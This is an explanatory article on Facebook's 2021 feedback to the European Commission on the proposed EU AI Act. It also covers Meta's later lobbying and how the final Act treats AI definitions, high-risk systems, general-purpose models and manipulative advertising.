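# Facebook's 2021 Feedback to the European Commission on the Proposed AI Act

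## What was Facebook responding to in 2021?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and Facebook filed comments that August through the Commission's "Have Your Say" website. Facebook renamed itself Meta that October. Meta publishes AI models that other firms build into their products, and it objects to several of the rules that the Act now contains for such models. The 2021 draft had no such rules. It sorted AI mainly by what people use it for, so Facebook had to work out where each of its many kinds of AI fell.

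### How the EU makes a law

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then amend and adopt it. They must agree on one text, which they do partly through formal votes and partly through closed talks known as trilogues. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) calls these talks "informal back-room compromise". Because the AI Act is a regulation, it would apply directly across the EU once adopted, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted at the time. A directive, the other common type of EU law, needs national laws to carry it out.

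The Commission was aiming for 12 to 18 months of negotiation, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *Call for views in response to the European Commission proposal*. Negotiations took about three years, and the procedure file in EU Monitor's *Harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (artificial intelligence act)* (2021) dates the final act to 13 June 2024.

The feedback period opened on 26 April 2021, five days after the Commission published its draft, so comments could only influence later versions. The Commission promised to publish every comment and summarise them for Parliament and Council, as the law firm Cooley explained to its clients in *EU's Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). A company that wrote to the Commission that summer was therefore also writing to the people who would amend the text. By 29 November, the presidency of the Council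 of the European Union had circulated a rewritten version, *Presidency compromise text* (2021).

Sources disagree about when the feedback period closed. Cooley's April notice gave 22 June, but the date later moved. Kirk, Righini and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins, put the close at 6 August and counted 304 responses. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, gave the same date in *EU proposed Artificial Intelligence Act*. Johnson's WIRED article *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, which described companies and interest groups lobbying to amend the proposal, gave 8 August. The 6 August date is better supported.

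The Commission had already consulted on AI in 2020, when it asked for views on a white paper, a document that sets out policy options before any law exists. It received 1,215 contributions, 352 of them from companies and business associations. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which introduces the 2021 draft, most respondents favoured a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the danger of a use, and most also wanted a narrow definition of AI. The draft took a risk-based approach but defined AI broadly.

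### What counted as AI, and who carried the duties

The draft had 85 articles and nine annexes, according to Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). Everything in it depended on Article 3(1), which defined an AI system as software that was developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I and that could, for objectives that humans define, "generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence its surroundings.

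Annex I listed three groups of techniques:

- machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, including deep learning;
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply rules written by people;
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

The last group covers a lot of ordinary software. This breadth was deliberate. Slides by the Commission official Scalzo give the aim as covering all AI, including older symbolic methods, and the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) notes that most AI systems then in use were still rule-based. The Commission could also update the list later without reopening the whole law. The European AI Forum's *Feedback to the European Commission's regulation proposal on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), submitted for a group of national AI associations, objected that the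 definition was too broad. But meeting the definition triggered very little by itself, because most obligations depended on whether a system fell into specific categories of use. HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a Stanford University policy brief, calls this combination of a wide definition and specific categories a hybrid approach.

The draft placed duties on two main parties. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, for payment or free of charge. The *user* operates the system under its own authority, excluding personal, non-professional activity. Facebook was therefore a user whenever it ran an AI system in its business, but someone scrolling through Facebook at home was not. If Facebook had built the system for its own use, it was also the provider. The final law replaces "user" with the clearer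 term *deployer*.

The draft applied to providers that supplied AI systems in the EU, wherever they were based, and to providers and users outside the EU when the system's output was used there. Being an American company therefore did not exempt Facebook.

### The ban on subliminal techniques

Article 5 banned social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public places. It also banned systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, mattered most for an advertising business, and it applied only if several conditions were all met.

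The ban applied only if a system deployed "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour", which requires intent and more than a trivial effect. The distortion also had to cause, or be likely to cause, "physical or psychological harm" to that person or someone else, so financial loss alone would not count. The ban covered selling such a system as well as using it.

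Article 3 defines 44 terms, but "subliminal techniques" is not one of them. The Commission's examples did little to clarify the term. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU to ban unacceptable 'subliminal' AI systems* (2021), Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president who presented the draft, mentioned a talking toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous. A later Commission briefing used a very similar doll to illustrate the separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, and its subliminal example was instead an inaudible sound that keeps truckers driving longer than is safe. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought both examples bordered on the fantastical.

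The more serious complaint from Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius was that the harm condition left the ban with little or nothing to prohibit. Harm can build up slowly, without any single event bad enough to point to, and they give the example of systems tuned to keep people engaged, where critics often see this happening. The draft's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose, added another limit: nobody could presume intent if the distortion came from factors outside the system that the provider or user did not control. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read this as excluding harm that arises from how a system's users behave. That could exclude a great deal of harm on a social network, where what people see depends heavily on what others post and click.

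The ban probably did not cover most targeted advertising, because advertisements are usually visible and few cause physical or psychological harm. The Commission also wrote in its memorandum that existing data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulation of adults. But the article did not expressly exempt advertising, and Facebook asked the Commission to be more explicit on this point. The EESC's *Regulation on artificial intelligence*, the opinion of an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, also recommended clarifying the prohibition.

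### High-risk systems, transparency and fines

Most of the draft dealt with high-risk systems, which had to meet a set of requirements before companies could sell or use them. Article 6 set out two ways a system could qualify as high-risk.

One route to high-risk status was through product safety law. An AI system was high-risk if it was a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if existing law already required an outside body to check that product before sale. Typical examples are lifts, toys, machinery and medical devices.

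The other route was Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services (including credit scoring), law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Article 7 allowed the Commission to add uses to the list, but only within those areas and only if the risk was at least as great as that of uses already on it.

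A system's *intended purpose* determined whether it was on the list. The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's description of its product would therefore largely determine how strictly the law treated it.

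The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and make it accurate and secure. Before selling the system, the provider had to verify that it met these requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider did this check itself. It then had to register the system in a public EU database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. The user had lighter duties. It had to follow the instructions, supply relevant data where it controlled the input, keep the logs, monitor the system's performance, and stop using it and tell the provider if something went wrong.

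Article 52 added transparency duties that applied whether or not a system was high-risk. People had to be told that they were dealing with an AI system, unless this was obvious, and told when a system was reading their emotions or using biometric data to sort them into categories. Anyone who used AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic but false image, recording or video, had to disclose that it was artificial, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and free expression.

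Article 71 set three levels of maximum fine, each a fixed sum or a percentage of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The maximum was €30 million or 6% for breaking one of the bans or the data rules for high-risk systems, €20 million or 4% for most other breaches, and €10 million or 2% for giving authorities false or incomplete information. Facebook was large enough that the percentage would determine its maximum fine, which helps explain why an undefined word in Article 5 mattered to the company.

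These categories covered Facebook's 2021 business unevenly. Feed ranking, the software that decides which posts a person sees, generates "recommendations" and so was plainly AI under Article 3. But Annex III did not list it, and the Commission had put rules on recommender systems into a separate proposal, the Digital Services Act. Content moderation software was in much the same position, although the annex did list deepfake detection by police. The annex's employment entry included "advertising vacancies", so a system intended to choose who sees a job advertisement could be high-risk, while one that chose who sees a shoe advertisement was not.

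### Models that other people adapt

Facebook also released research models and open-source tools such as PyTorch, a widely used software kit for building machine learning systems. The draft addressed this activity least. It neither defined general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and go into many products, nor set duties for them. This was by design: the draft regulated concrete high-risk uses, with "no regulation of the technology as such", in the words of Scalzo's slides. Some respondents liked this approach, including CIPL (2021), a data policy think tank.

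Suppose a start-up in Lyon takes a language model that Facebook has published, trains it further on job applications, and sells the result under its own name as a tool for screening candidates. Recruitment is a use listed in Annex III, and the start-up is the provider, so it has all of a provider's duties, including documenting how it used and modified any pre-trained system from a third party. It may not know much about the data Facebook used to train the original model. The draft addressed this problem only in recital 60, which listed suppliers of "software tools and components, pre-trained models and data" among the third parties that should cooperate "as appropriate" with providers and users. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty of its own.

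The start-up would bear the costs too. *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Pinoy DB's repost of the WIRED article, cites a study in which Commission staff estimated that compliance would cost about €10,000 for a single AI project. They put a company's initial overall costs at about €30,000, falling towards €20,000 with experience. They also expected "a complex sharing of liabilities" because developers acquire models and customise them.

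This was mostly favorable to Facebook, but it left some risk. Article 28 moved the provider's duties to whoever changed the purpose of a high-risk system or substantially modified it, and released the original provider. But it covered only systems that were already high-risk, so it did not directly address a general model that became high-risk through someone else's use. Facebook might itself have become the provider of a high-risk system if its documentation had recommended a model for screening job applicants. The draft also contained no general exemption for research or open-source software. It did tie market supply to "commercial activity", which left room to argue about whether the rules covered a model that a company released free of charge for other researchers to use.

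Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the same gap could let a vendor escape the ban on manipulative systems by selling a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it. They argued that the ban depended on intent to manipulate, which few vendors would admit.

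## What did Facebook ask the Commission to change?

Facebook asked for at least two changes to the 2021 draft. It wanted a tighter definition of high-risk systems and clarification on whether the ban on subliminal techniques applied to targeted advertising. The evidence for both requests comes from accounts by people who read the submission.

Johnson's WIRED article of 1 September 2021 gives the fullest account of Facebook's requests, though it spends only one sentence on each. Facebook Ireland Limited filed the submission on 6 August 2021 under the reference F2665607, according to a footnote in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022), a policy paper from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit research group. According to the paper, Facebook and Google both pointed out that the term "subliminal technique" was unclear. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, wrote that companies "like Facebook",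 which use machine learning to target advertisements, were particularly keen for the Commission to clarify the phrase.

None of these accounts covers Facebook's views on the draft's definition of AI or on general-purpose systems, so its 2021 position on both is undocumented. Other companies' requests don't show what it was, because their businesses differed from Facebook's.

### Facebook's comments on the 2020 white paper

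Facebook explained its earlier reasoning in comments on the Commission's white paper, which it filed on 14 June 2020. The next day Nick Clegg, the company's vice-president for global affairs, summarised them in *Collaborating on the future of AI governance in the EU* (2020).

Clegg agreed that the EU should regulate the highest-risk uses of AI and wrote that "the question is how to define high-risk AI". He urged the Commission to be precise about what AI was and which sectors, subsectors and uses within them were high-risk. He also objected that the phrases "immaterial damage" and "exceptional circumstances" were broad and undefined. Immaterial damage is harm other than injury or loss of property, such as a loss of privacy or dignity. Critics of social networks often complain of this kind of harm, so the phrase could have put much of Facebook's business in the high-risk category.

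Clegg's other main recommendation was to model enforcement on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, a company assesses the risks of its own work, and regulators step in if it does this badly or fails to reduce the risks it finds. The white paper had proposed that regulators or outside auditors check AI systems before they were deployed in the EU, which Clegg thought could overburden developers and hold back innovation.

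The 2021 draft went some way towards this by letting companies check most Annex III systems themselves, but it did not let them decide which uses were high-risk. A company that disliked its classification had to argue about the draft's wording.

### The definition of AI

Clegg had asked for a precise definition of AI before the Commission drafted one. After the draft appeared, several other respondents asked for a narrower definition. Tech Monitor quotes techUK, a British industry body, as complaining that the definition "goes beyond what would normally be considered as 'intelligent'" and seemed to cover statistical software and even general computer programs. Huawei and IBM also wanted it narrowed. DOT Europe (2021), a trade body for online and tech companies, wanted to exclude purely statistical systems and linear programming, a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits.

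A narrower definition of AI would probably not have helped Facebook much, because its feed ranking and advertising systems rely on machine learning, which any plausible definition includes. The makers of ordinary statistical and planning software had more to gain.

By contrast, Haataja and Bryson (2022) wanted a broader definition of AI. Meeri Haataja runs a Finnish AI company and Joanna Bryson is a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, and they broadly supported the draft. In *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, they argued that the law should define AI by its applications and treat the techniques in Annex I only as examples, so that it would also cover any other automated method that produced similar results. They warned that with a closed list, a company might replace a well-understood technique with an obscure one just because the latter was not listed.

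### What makes a system high-risk

According to WIRED, Facebook complained that the draft's terms for defining high-risk systems were too broad and would lead to overregulation. WIRED did not say which terms. Facebook may have meant fundamental rights, which are broad and which the draft used to define high-risk systems by counting a threat to them as a reason for the label. This is a guess based on Clegg's 2020 objection to "immaterial damage".

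Other respondents were more specific. Equifax and Mastercard opposed a blanket high-risk label for AI used to assess creditworthiness, saying it would raise costs and make the assessments less accurate. TechUK wanted the label only for systems with a high probability of harming a user. That test would suit a company with a very large audience, because a system used by hundreds of millions of people could pass it by having a small chance of harming each person and still harm thousands.

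The high-risk label mattered because it carried most of the draft's compliance costs. In its impact assessment, the Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk, and Commission staff estimated in a study that compliance would cost €1.6 billion to €3.3 billion a year worldwide by 2025. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from large technology firms, estimated more than €10 billion. The estimates differed partly because the think tank counted the cost of setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard. Commission staff left this cost out because they believed most AI companies already had such a system. Ben Mueller, who wrote the think tank's study, told WIRED that the debate depended on "what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

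Haataja and Bryson thought the list itself would be "hard to challenge". The Commission had compiled it from a large pool of suggestions by the European Parliament, standards bodies, its own expert group and public consultations. They added that organisations using AI in the listed fields rarely disputed the categories. This is useful evidence about employers or banks, but weaker evidence about a social network whose general advertising system might fall under the employment entry by accident. It also does not quite answer Facebook's complaint as WIRED reported it, because recruitment can belong on the list even if the entry's wording covers too much.

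Some academics thought the draft was too narrow here. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) wanted the Commission to have broader power to add high-risk systems later (*Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*).

### Whether the ban reached targeted advertising

WIRED reported that Facebook wanted the Commission to be more explicit about whether the ban extended to targeted advertising. None of the accounts mentions a request for an exemption. As an advertising company, Facebook would have preferred to hear that its main product was legal, but even from an unfavorable answer it would have learned which systems to change to avoid the draft's highest fine, which applied to breaches of the ban.

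The key word was "subliminal", which had no settled meaning in EU law. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023), a paper that Huawei funded, starts from the definition used in psychology, in which a stimulus is subliminal if it is strong enough to affect what a person does but too weak for the person to notice. In one experiment it describes, a car used faint vibrations in the seat and seatbelt to tell drivers how much energy they were using. People drove more economically, including those who said they had not felt anything.

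On this narrow reading, targeted advertising is not prohibited, because people can see the advertisement. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a system that uses sensors to work out when someone last filled a water bottle, and shows them a Coca-Cola commercial once they are thirsty. They may not know why the commercial appeared at that moment, but they did see it, so the technique is not subliminal.

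Under the narrow reading, the ban would also prohibit very little. Bermúdez and colleagues report that subliminal effects, if they exist, are weak, tend to vanish within a tenth of a second, and seem to prompt only actions that a person already intends. They preferred a broader reading, under which a technique can count as subliminal even if people see the message, as long as they don't see how it influences them.

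That broad reading could apply to Facebook's business. In their first example, researchers showed Facebook users different versions of a make-up advertisement depending on their predicted personality. Extroverts saw the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", and introverts saw "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Advertisements that matched the viewer's personality led to 50 per cent more purchases than untargeted ones, although other researchers have questioned the method. Even on the broad reading, selling more make-up would not have broken the ban, which also required physical or psychological harm. But Facebook would have had to check whether each kind of targeting might cause such harm, which is much more work than checking for hidden sounds and images.

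Groups that wanted a stronger ban also disliked the word "subliminal". In its own 2021 comments, the Future of Life Institute asked for a lower threshold for subliminal manipulation, arguing that advertising technology built to maximise clicks could be addictive and lead people to poor mental health, misinformation or extremism. Its January 2022 paper proposed deleting "subliminal techniques" so that the ban would cover any manipulative technique, and adding harm to society to the harms that counted. The paper cites Facebook and Google as evidence of a "broad consensus" that the wording was a problem, but there was no such consensus on how to fix it. Deleting the phrase would have settled Facebook's question by removing the best argument that its advertisements were outside the ban.

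### A job advertisement under the 2021 draft

An invented case shows how these points fit together. It is an illustration, not an argument that Facebook is known to have made.

Suppose a haulage firm in Rotterdam pays Facebook to advertise a depot manager job. The firm chooses the region, and Facebook's software chooses who sees the advertisement there. The software has learned from past clicks, and more men than women have clicked on similar advertisements, so it shows this one mostly to men.

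The software uses machine learning to determine what each person sees, so it is an AI system under Article 3 and almost certainly under the narrower definitions too.

The ban does not apply. The advertisement is visible, so it is not "subliminal" on the narrow reading of the word. The broad reading is more arguable, because nobody knows why they did or did not see the advertisement. But the women who missed it lost a chance at a job, which is not a harm the ban covered. The Future of Life Institute's amendment might have changed this, because it suggested equality as one of the values that "societal harm" could protect. Even then, a regulator would have had to show that the system manipulated someone and that its purpose was to distort their behaviour. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wanted to delete "in order to" from the ban because AI can manipulate people without anyone intending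 it.

The remaining entry is point 4 of Annex III, on employment. Whether it applies depends on what Facebook intends the software for. Facebook could say that it built a general advertising system, which carries ads for shoes and holidays as well as jobs. A regulator could reply that Facebook, in its own sales material, invites employers to advertise vacancies. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither has clearly stronger support in the text.

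If the regulator won, Facebook would have a provider's duties, including the rules on training data. It would have trouble meeting those rules with the click history, which reflects real differences in who applies for which jobs. Haataja and Bryson considered datasets "free of bias" an impossible standard and wanted the law to require documented, proportionate effort instead. It is also unclear who the "user" would be, since Facebook runs the software but the haulage firm sets the region and pays for the result.

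Clearer wording in the annex could have included Facebook's software, by covering any system that delivers job advertisements, or excluded it, by covering only systems built solely for recruitment. The narrower wording would still have covered a job site running much the same software. Facebook's complaint that the terms were too broad suggests that it wanted the narrower wording, but no account gives the wording it proposed for any entry.

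### What other companies wanted for general-purpose systems

WIRED described the treatment of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, as one of the main disputes between companies and the Commission. It said Google, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI had asked for changes. It did not name Facebook among them, either because Facebook did not comment on the subject or because WIRED left its comments out.

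In its 13-page response, Google argued that the creators of general-purpose systems would find it difficult or impossible to comply with the rules. It asked for a new definition of "deployer", separate from the provider, so that businesses would be liable for the changes they made to a system.

Microsoft also wanted a deployer role, and its *A Balancing Act* (2021) explains why with the example of a restaurant that buys a text analysis service. Using the service to find praise in customer reviews is low risk, but using it to search job applicants' CVs for keywords could affect their fundamental rights. Microsoft pointed out that the supplier often cannot see how a customer uses the service, and wanted the duties to fall on whoever is closest to the people affected.

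But Microsoft also asked the Commission to move the reference to technology suppliers from recital 60 to the main body of the law. Depending on the wording, this could have turned a suggestion that suppliers cooperate into a duty. The Lyon start-up that builds a recruitment tool on a published model might then have had a legal right to the model maker's help. Google's reported request would not have given the start-up a similar right. OpenAI instead urged the Commission not to ban general-purpose systems in future, even if some of their uses were high-risk.

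Facebook did not necessarily agree with any of them. Microsoft sold its service, so it could use a contract to ask customers how they were using it. Facebook gave away much of its research and software, and would often not have known who its users were. A deployer role would have suited Facebook, but a binding duty to help everyone who built on its models might have been harder to meet.

The Future of Life Institute agreed with Google that the draft should account for systems with many purposes, but for nearly the opposite reason. It feared that judging a system by a single use "could allow increasingly transformative technologies to evade regulatory scrutiny". Future of Life Institute (2022) later cited a policy paper by ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, which argued that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act could stifle innovation, the reverse of the companies'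 usual argument. The start-up in Lyon, left with all of a provider's duties, shows how that could happen.

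## What did Meta argue during the negotiations, and what did the final law say?

Between 2022 and 2024, Meta funded research on how workable the draft was and sent member states detailed amendments. The final Act was fairly reassuring on the question Facebook had raised about advertising in 2021. It also created an exemption from the high-risk label, but this probably helps Meta's advertising business very little. The Act added rules on AI models, including a copyright duty that Meta had opposed.

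### Open Loop

Open Loop, a programme supported by Meta, has companies try out planned laws before legislators adopt them, a method it calls policy prototyping. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Andrade and Zarra, 2022) reports on the first phase of the programme's work on the EU draft. Meta designed and ran this phase with the Estonian government and Malta's Digital Innovation Authority. For three weeks in June and July 2022, 62 people from 53 companies read extracts from the draft in a closed online forum and answered questions about them. Forty-two of the companies had fewer than 50 employees, and four had more than 250.

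Most participants found the provisions clear and feasible. They objected most to the rule that training data be complete and free of errors, which they considered unrealistic. They were also unsure how much detail the technical documentation needed. When they discussed risk, they focused more on technical causes, such as biased data, than on the possible effects on people.

Participants understood the draft's definitions of provider and user, but 45 per cent of the 48 who answered disagreed that the distinction was always clear in practice. In one exercise, a company sells a machine learning model to a hospital. Most participants called the company the provider and the hospital the user, but some pointed out that this could change if the hospital fed in its own data or built the model into a larger system. Andrade and Zarra also asked whether the maker of a general model should meet the same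 requirements as a company that builds it into a high-risk product. They did not answer the question, and a year later it was the main dispute in the negotiations.

The exercise measured what companies thought they could do, and Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that participants may have misjudged this and had an interest in the outcome. Meta also had an interest in the outcome, and it offered participants sessions with its AI researchers and, for some who continued to the second phase, advertising credits on its platforms. But the results don't look like advocacy for Meta. The first phase did not test the ban on manipulation or the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk, the two subjects on which Facebook is known to have asked for changes in 2021.

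Open Loop's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the programme's summary of its five reports, states that the 2024 Act incorporated many of its key recommendations. Some of them do overlap with the Act, which, for example, requires data to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". But Parliament had already proposed that softer standard when Open Loop asked companies about it, and Haataja and Bryson had separately called for something similar. Open Loop therefore did not originate the change, though it may have helped keep it in the final law.

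### What Meta wanted from the negotiators

By the summer of 2023 the negotiators had three texts: the Commission's draft, the Council's version of 6 December 2022 and Parliament's of 14 June 2023 (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose AI. The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and let the Commission work out the details later. Parliament wanted separate duties for "foundation models", its term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, had made the subject much more urgent.

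The argument against regulating models is that the danger depends on how they are used, as in Microsoft's restaurant example. Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that the law should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology". *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023), from CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Meta, made keeping a risk-based approach its first recommendation.

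The case for regulating general models is that some risks, such as biased training data, enter when the model is made, and every product built on it may inherit them. A rule that applies only to the start-up in Lyon puts the duty on the company with the least information. This seems a good argument for making model developers share information, but a weaker one for treating every general model as high-risk, an approach Parliament had considered and dropped.

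Much of what is known about Meta's lobbying in these years comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Its *Byte by byte*, which draws on documents from the Swedish government, reports that Meta sent member states a 134-page table. Three columns gave the Commission, Parliament and Council texts. In the fourth column, which the negotiators' own working document used for the draft agreement, Meta put its suggested wording and its reasons for changing dozens of provisions. The group also quotes Meta as saying that the Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright", and reports that Meta objected to a duty to report the environmental impact of models. It does not quote Meta on whether the Act should regulate models at all.

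Most of the group's other evidence concerns Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By the group's count, members of Parliament registered 277 meetings about AI in 2023, up to mid-October, and 185 of them were with companies or trade associations. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most. An earlier report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, also names Google and Microsoft when it discusses general-purpose AI. Google (2023), not Meta, asked the negotiators to reject an extra tier of rules for the most capable models.

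These figures are good evidence of unequal access, but weaker evidence of what that access achieved. *Byte by byte* concluded that large technology companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping out the requirements it recommended. But it appeared before the negotiations ended, while France, Germany and Italy were reportedly resisting any regulation of foundation models, and the negotiators later agreed on a chapter of such requirements.

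### The chapter on general-purpose models

The compromise had two tiers. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, had proposed a similar structure on 1 December 2023, a week before the deal. Its proposal set transparency duties for all foundation models and stricter duties for those with a large impact on society. The centre presented this as common ground between the negotiators, not as its own ideal.

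Under the final Act, the provider of any general-purpose AI model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The Act calls the large-scale risks of the most capable models "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

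Microsoft and others failed to get the law to regulate only uses of AI. Meta lost the argument on copyright, and *Generative AI, copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) examines the resulting obligations. The environmental requirement was milder, since the documentation must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption but not its wider environmental impact. Microsoft had similarly asked to limit the requirement to energy efficiency.

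The final law exempts providers of open-source models from some duties, unless the model has systemic risk, as Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models* had complained that Parliament's exemption for open-source software expressly left out models. *EU AI Act* (2023), from the business group Polish Confederation Lewiatan, wanted the exemption to include them. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* describes a more modest request by several open-source organisations, which welcomed rules for foundation models but wanted some of them to apply only to commercial use. The final law is closer to this last position.

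The start-up in Lyon gains from the chapter if it buys access to a closed model, because the provider must now give it information. If it uses an open-source model without systemic risk, the provider is exempt from that duty, but only if the provider publishes the model's parameters and information about its architecture and use. The start-up can't learn much about the training data from the parameters, which are the numbers set during training. The public summary of training content may help a little.

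People still disagree about whether the chapter fits a risk-based approach. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers argues that this is the right approach to AI but that important provisions of the Act do not really follow it. That criticism does not imply that models should have no rules, since a model can itself be a source of risk.

### The definition of AI

The final Article 3(1) no longer refers to a list of techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Such a system may also adapt after release. The wording is close to the definition that member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, approved in November 2023.

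Clegg had asked for precision in 2020, as had many others. The word "infers" excludes some ordinary software, because a program that only follows rules written by people does not infer anything in this sense. Polish Confederation Lewiatan had called the Commission's definition extremely broad and preferred Parliament's version, which also dropped the list. But Haataja and Bryson, who wanted a broader law, had also opposed a closed list, so the change did not simply favour industry.

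In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the definition, as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on the Definition of an AI System* reports. They exclude basic data processing, some long-established methods of mathematical optimisation and simple statistical predictions, which is roughly what DOT Europe had asked for in 2021. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU expands on AI definitions under act* (2025) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The guidelines hardly matter for Meta, because the definition still includes machine learning.

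### The way out of the high-risk label

In 2021 Facebook had complained that the terms defining high-risk systems were too broad. The final Act keeps Annex III but adds exceptions in Article 6(3). A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, which can be the case when it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
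- improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The provider decides whether an exception applies, and must document its reasoning. This resembles the self-assessment that Clegg recommended in 2020, but other companies took similar positions. Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to classify all AI used in employment as high-risk without looking at each case, and Microsoft supported Parliament's version of the opt-out. Parliament's own legal service criticised a later compromise for leaving producers too much freedom to decide. *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (Aszódi, 2023) presents a statement in which 118 organisations blamed the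 change on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players".

The exceptions do not cover systems that profile people, which matters a great deal to an advertising company. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as people's interests, behaviour or performance at work, and a system on the list that does this is always high-risk. For example, software that uses people's past clicks to predict who will respond to the haulage firm's job advertisement in Rotterdam is profiling them, so if it falls under Annex III at all, the exceptions in Article 6(3) cannot apply to it.

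The annex has also become more explicit about job advertising. The 2021 entry on recruitment mentioned "advertising vacancies", and the final one mentions systems intended "to place targeted job advertisements". This strengthens the regulator's side of the Rotterdam case. Meta could still argue that it intends its software for advertisements in general, but the text now describes specifically what the software does for the haulage firm. If Facebook's complaint in 2021 was about this entry, the negotiators went against it.

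The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are also fairly strict. According to the law firm Freshfields, a company cannot avoid the high-risk label by splitting a system into parts, and only genuinely separable components that do procedural or preparatory work can stay outside it. A later law postponed the rules on Annex III systems until 2 December 2027, according to the consultation text in ACT | The App Association's *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines for high-risk AI systems*.

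Parliament's May 2023 text added the recommender systems of very large online platforms to the high-risk list, as Deloitte reported at the time. This would have included the software that ranks Facebook's feed, which the 2021 draft had left out. Negotiators rejected the addition, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions*. The rejection probably benefited Meta more than anything in Article 6(3), because feed ranking is central to its business and constantly profiles people.

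Annex III also has a new entry for AI systems whose providers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. The EU AI Act's *Recital 62* exempts systems whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. An advertising system does not fit that exception, since voters see the advertisements, but Meta can again say that it did not build the system to influence votes. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), a response to the draft guidelines, describes the high-risk rules as particularly relevant to the integrity of elections.

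### Advertising and the ban on manipulation

Facebook also asked in 2021 for clarity on whether the ban on subliminal techniques covered targeted advertising. The final Act addresses advertising directly, but only in Recital 29, which says that common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation if they comply with the law.

The ban became broader. Article 5(1)(a) now covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. It applies if the objective *or the effect* is to distort behaviour, so a regulator no longer has to prove intent. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces the broader scope to Parliament's amendments. The ban still requires harm, but "significant harm" replaces physical or psychological harm, and under recital 29 this can include damage to financial interests.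 The distortion must also seriously impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

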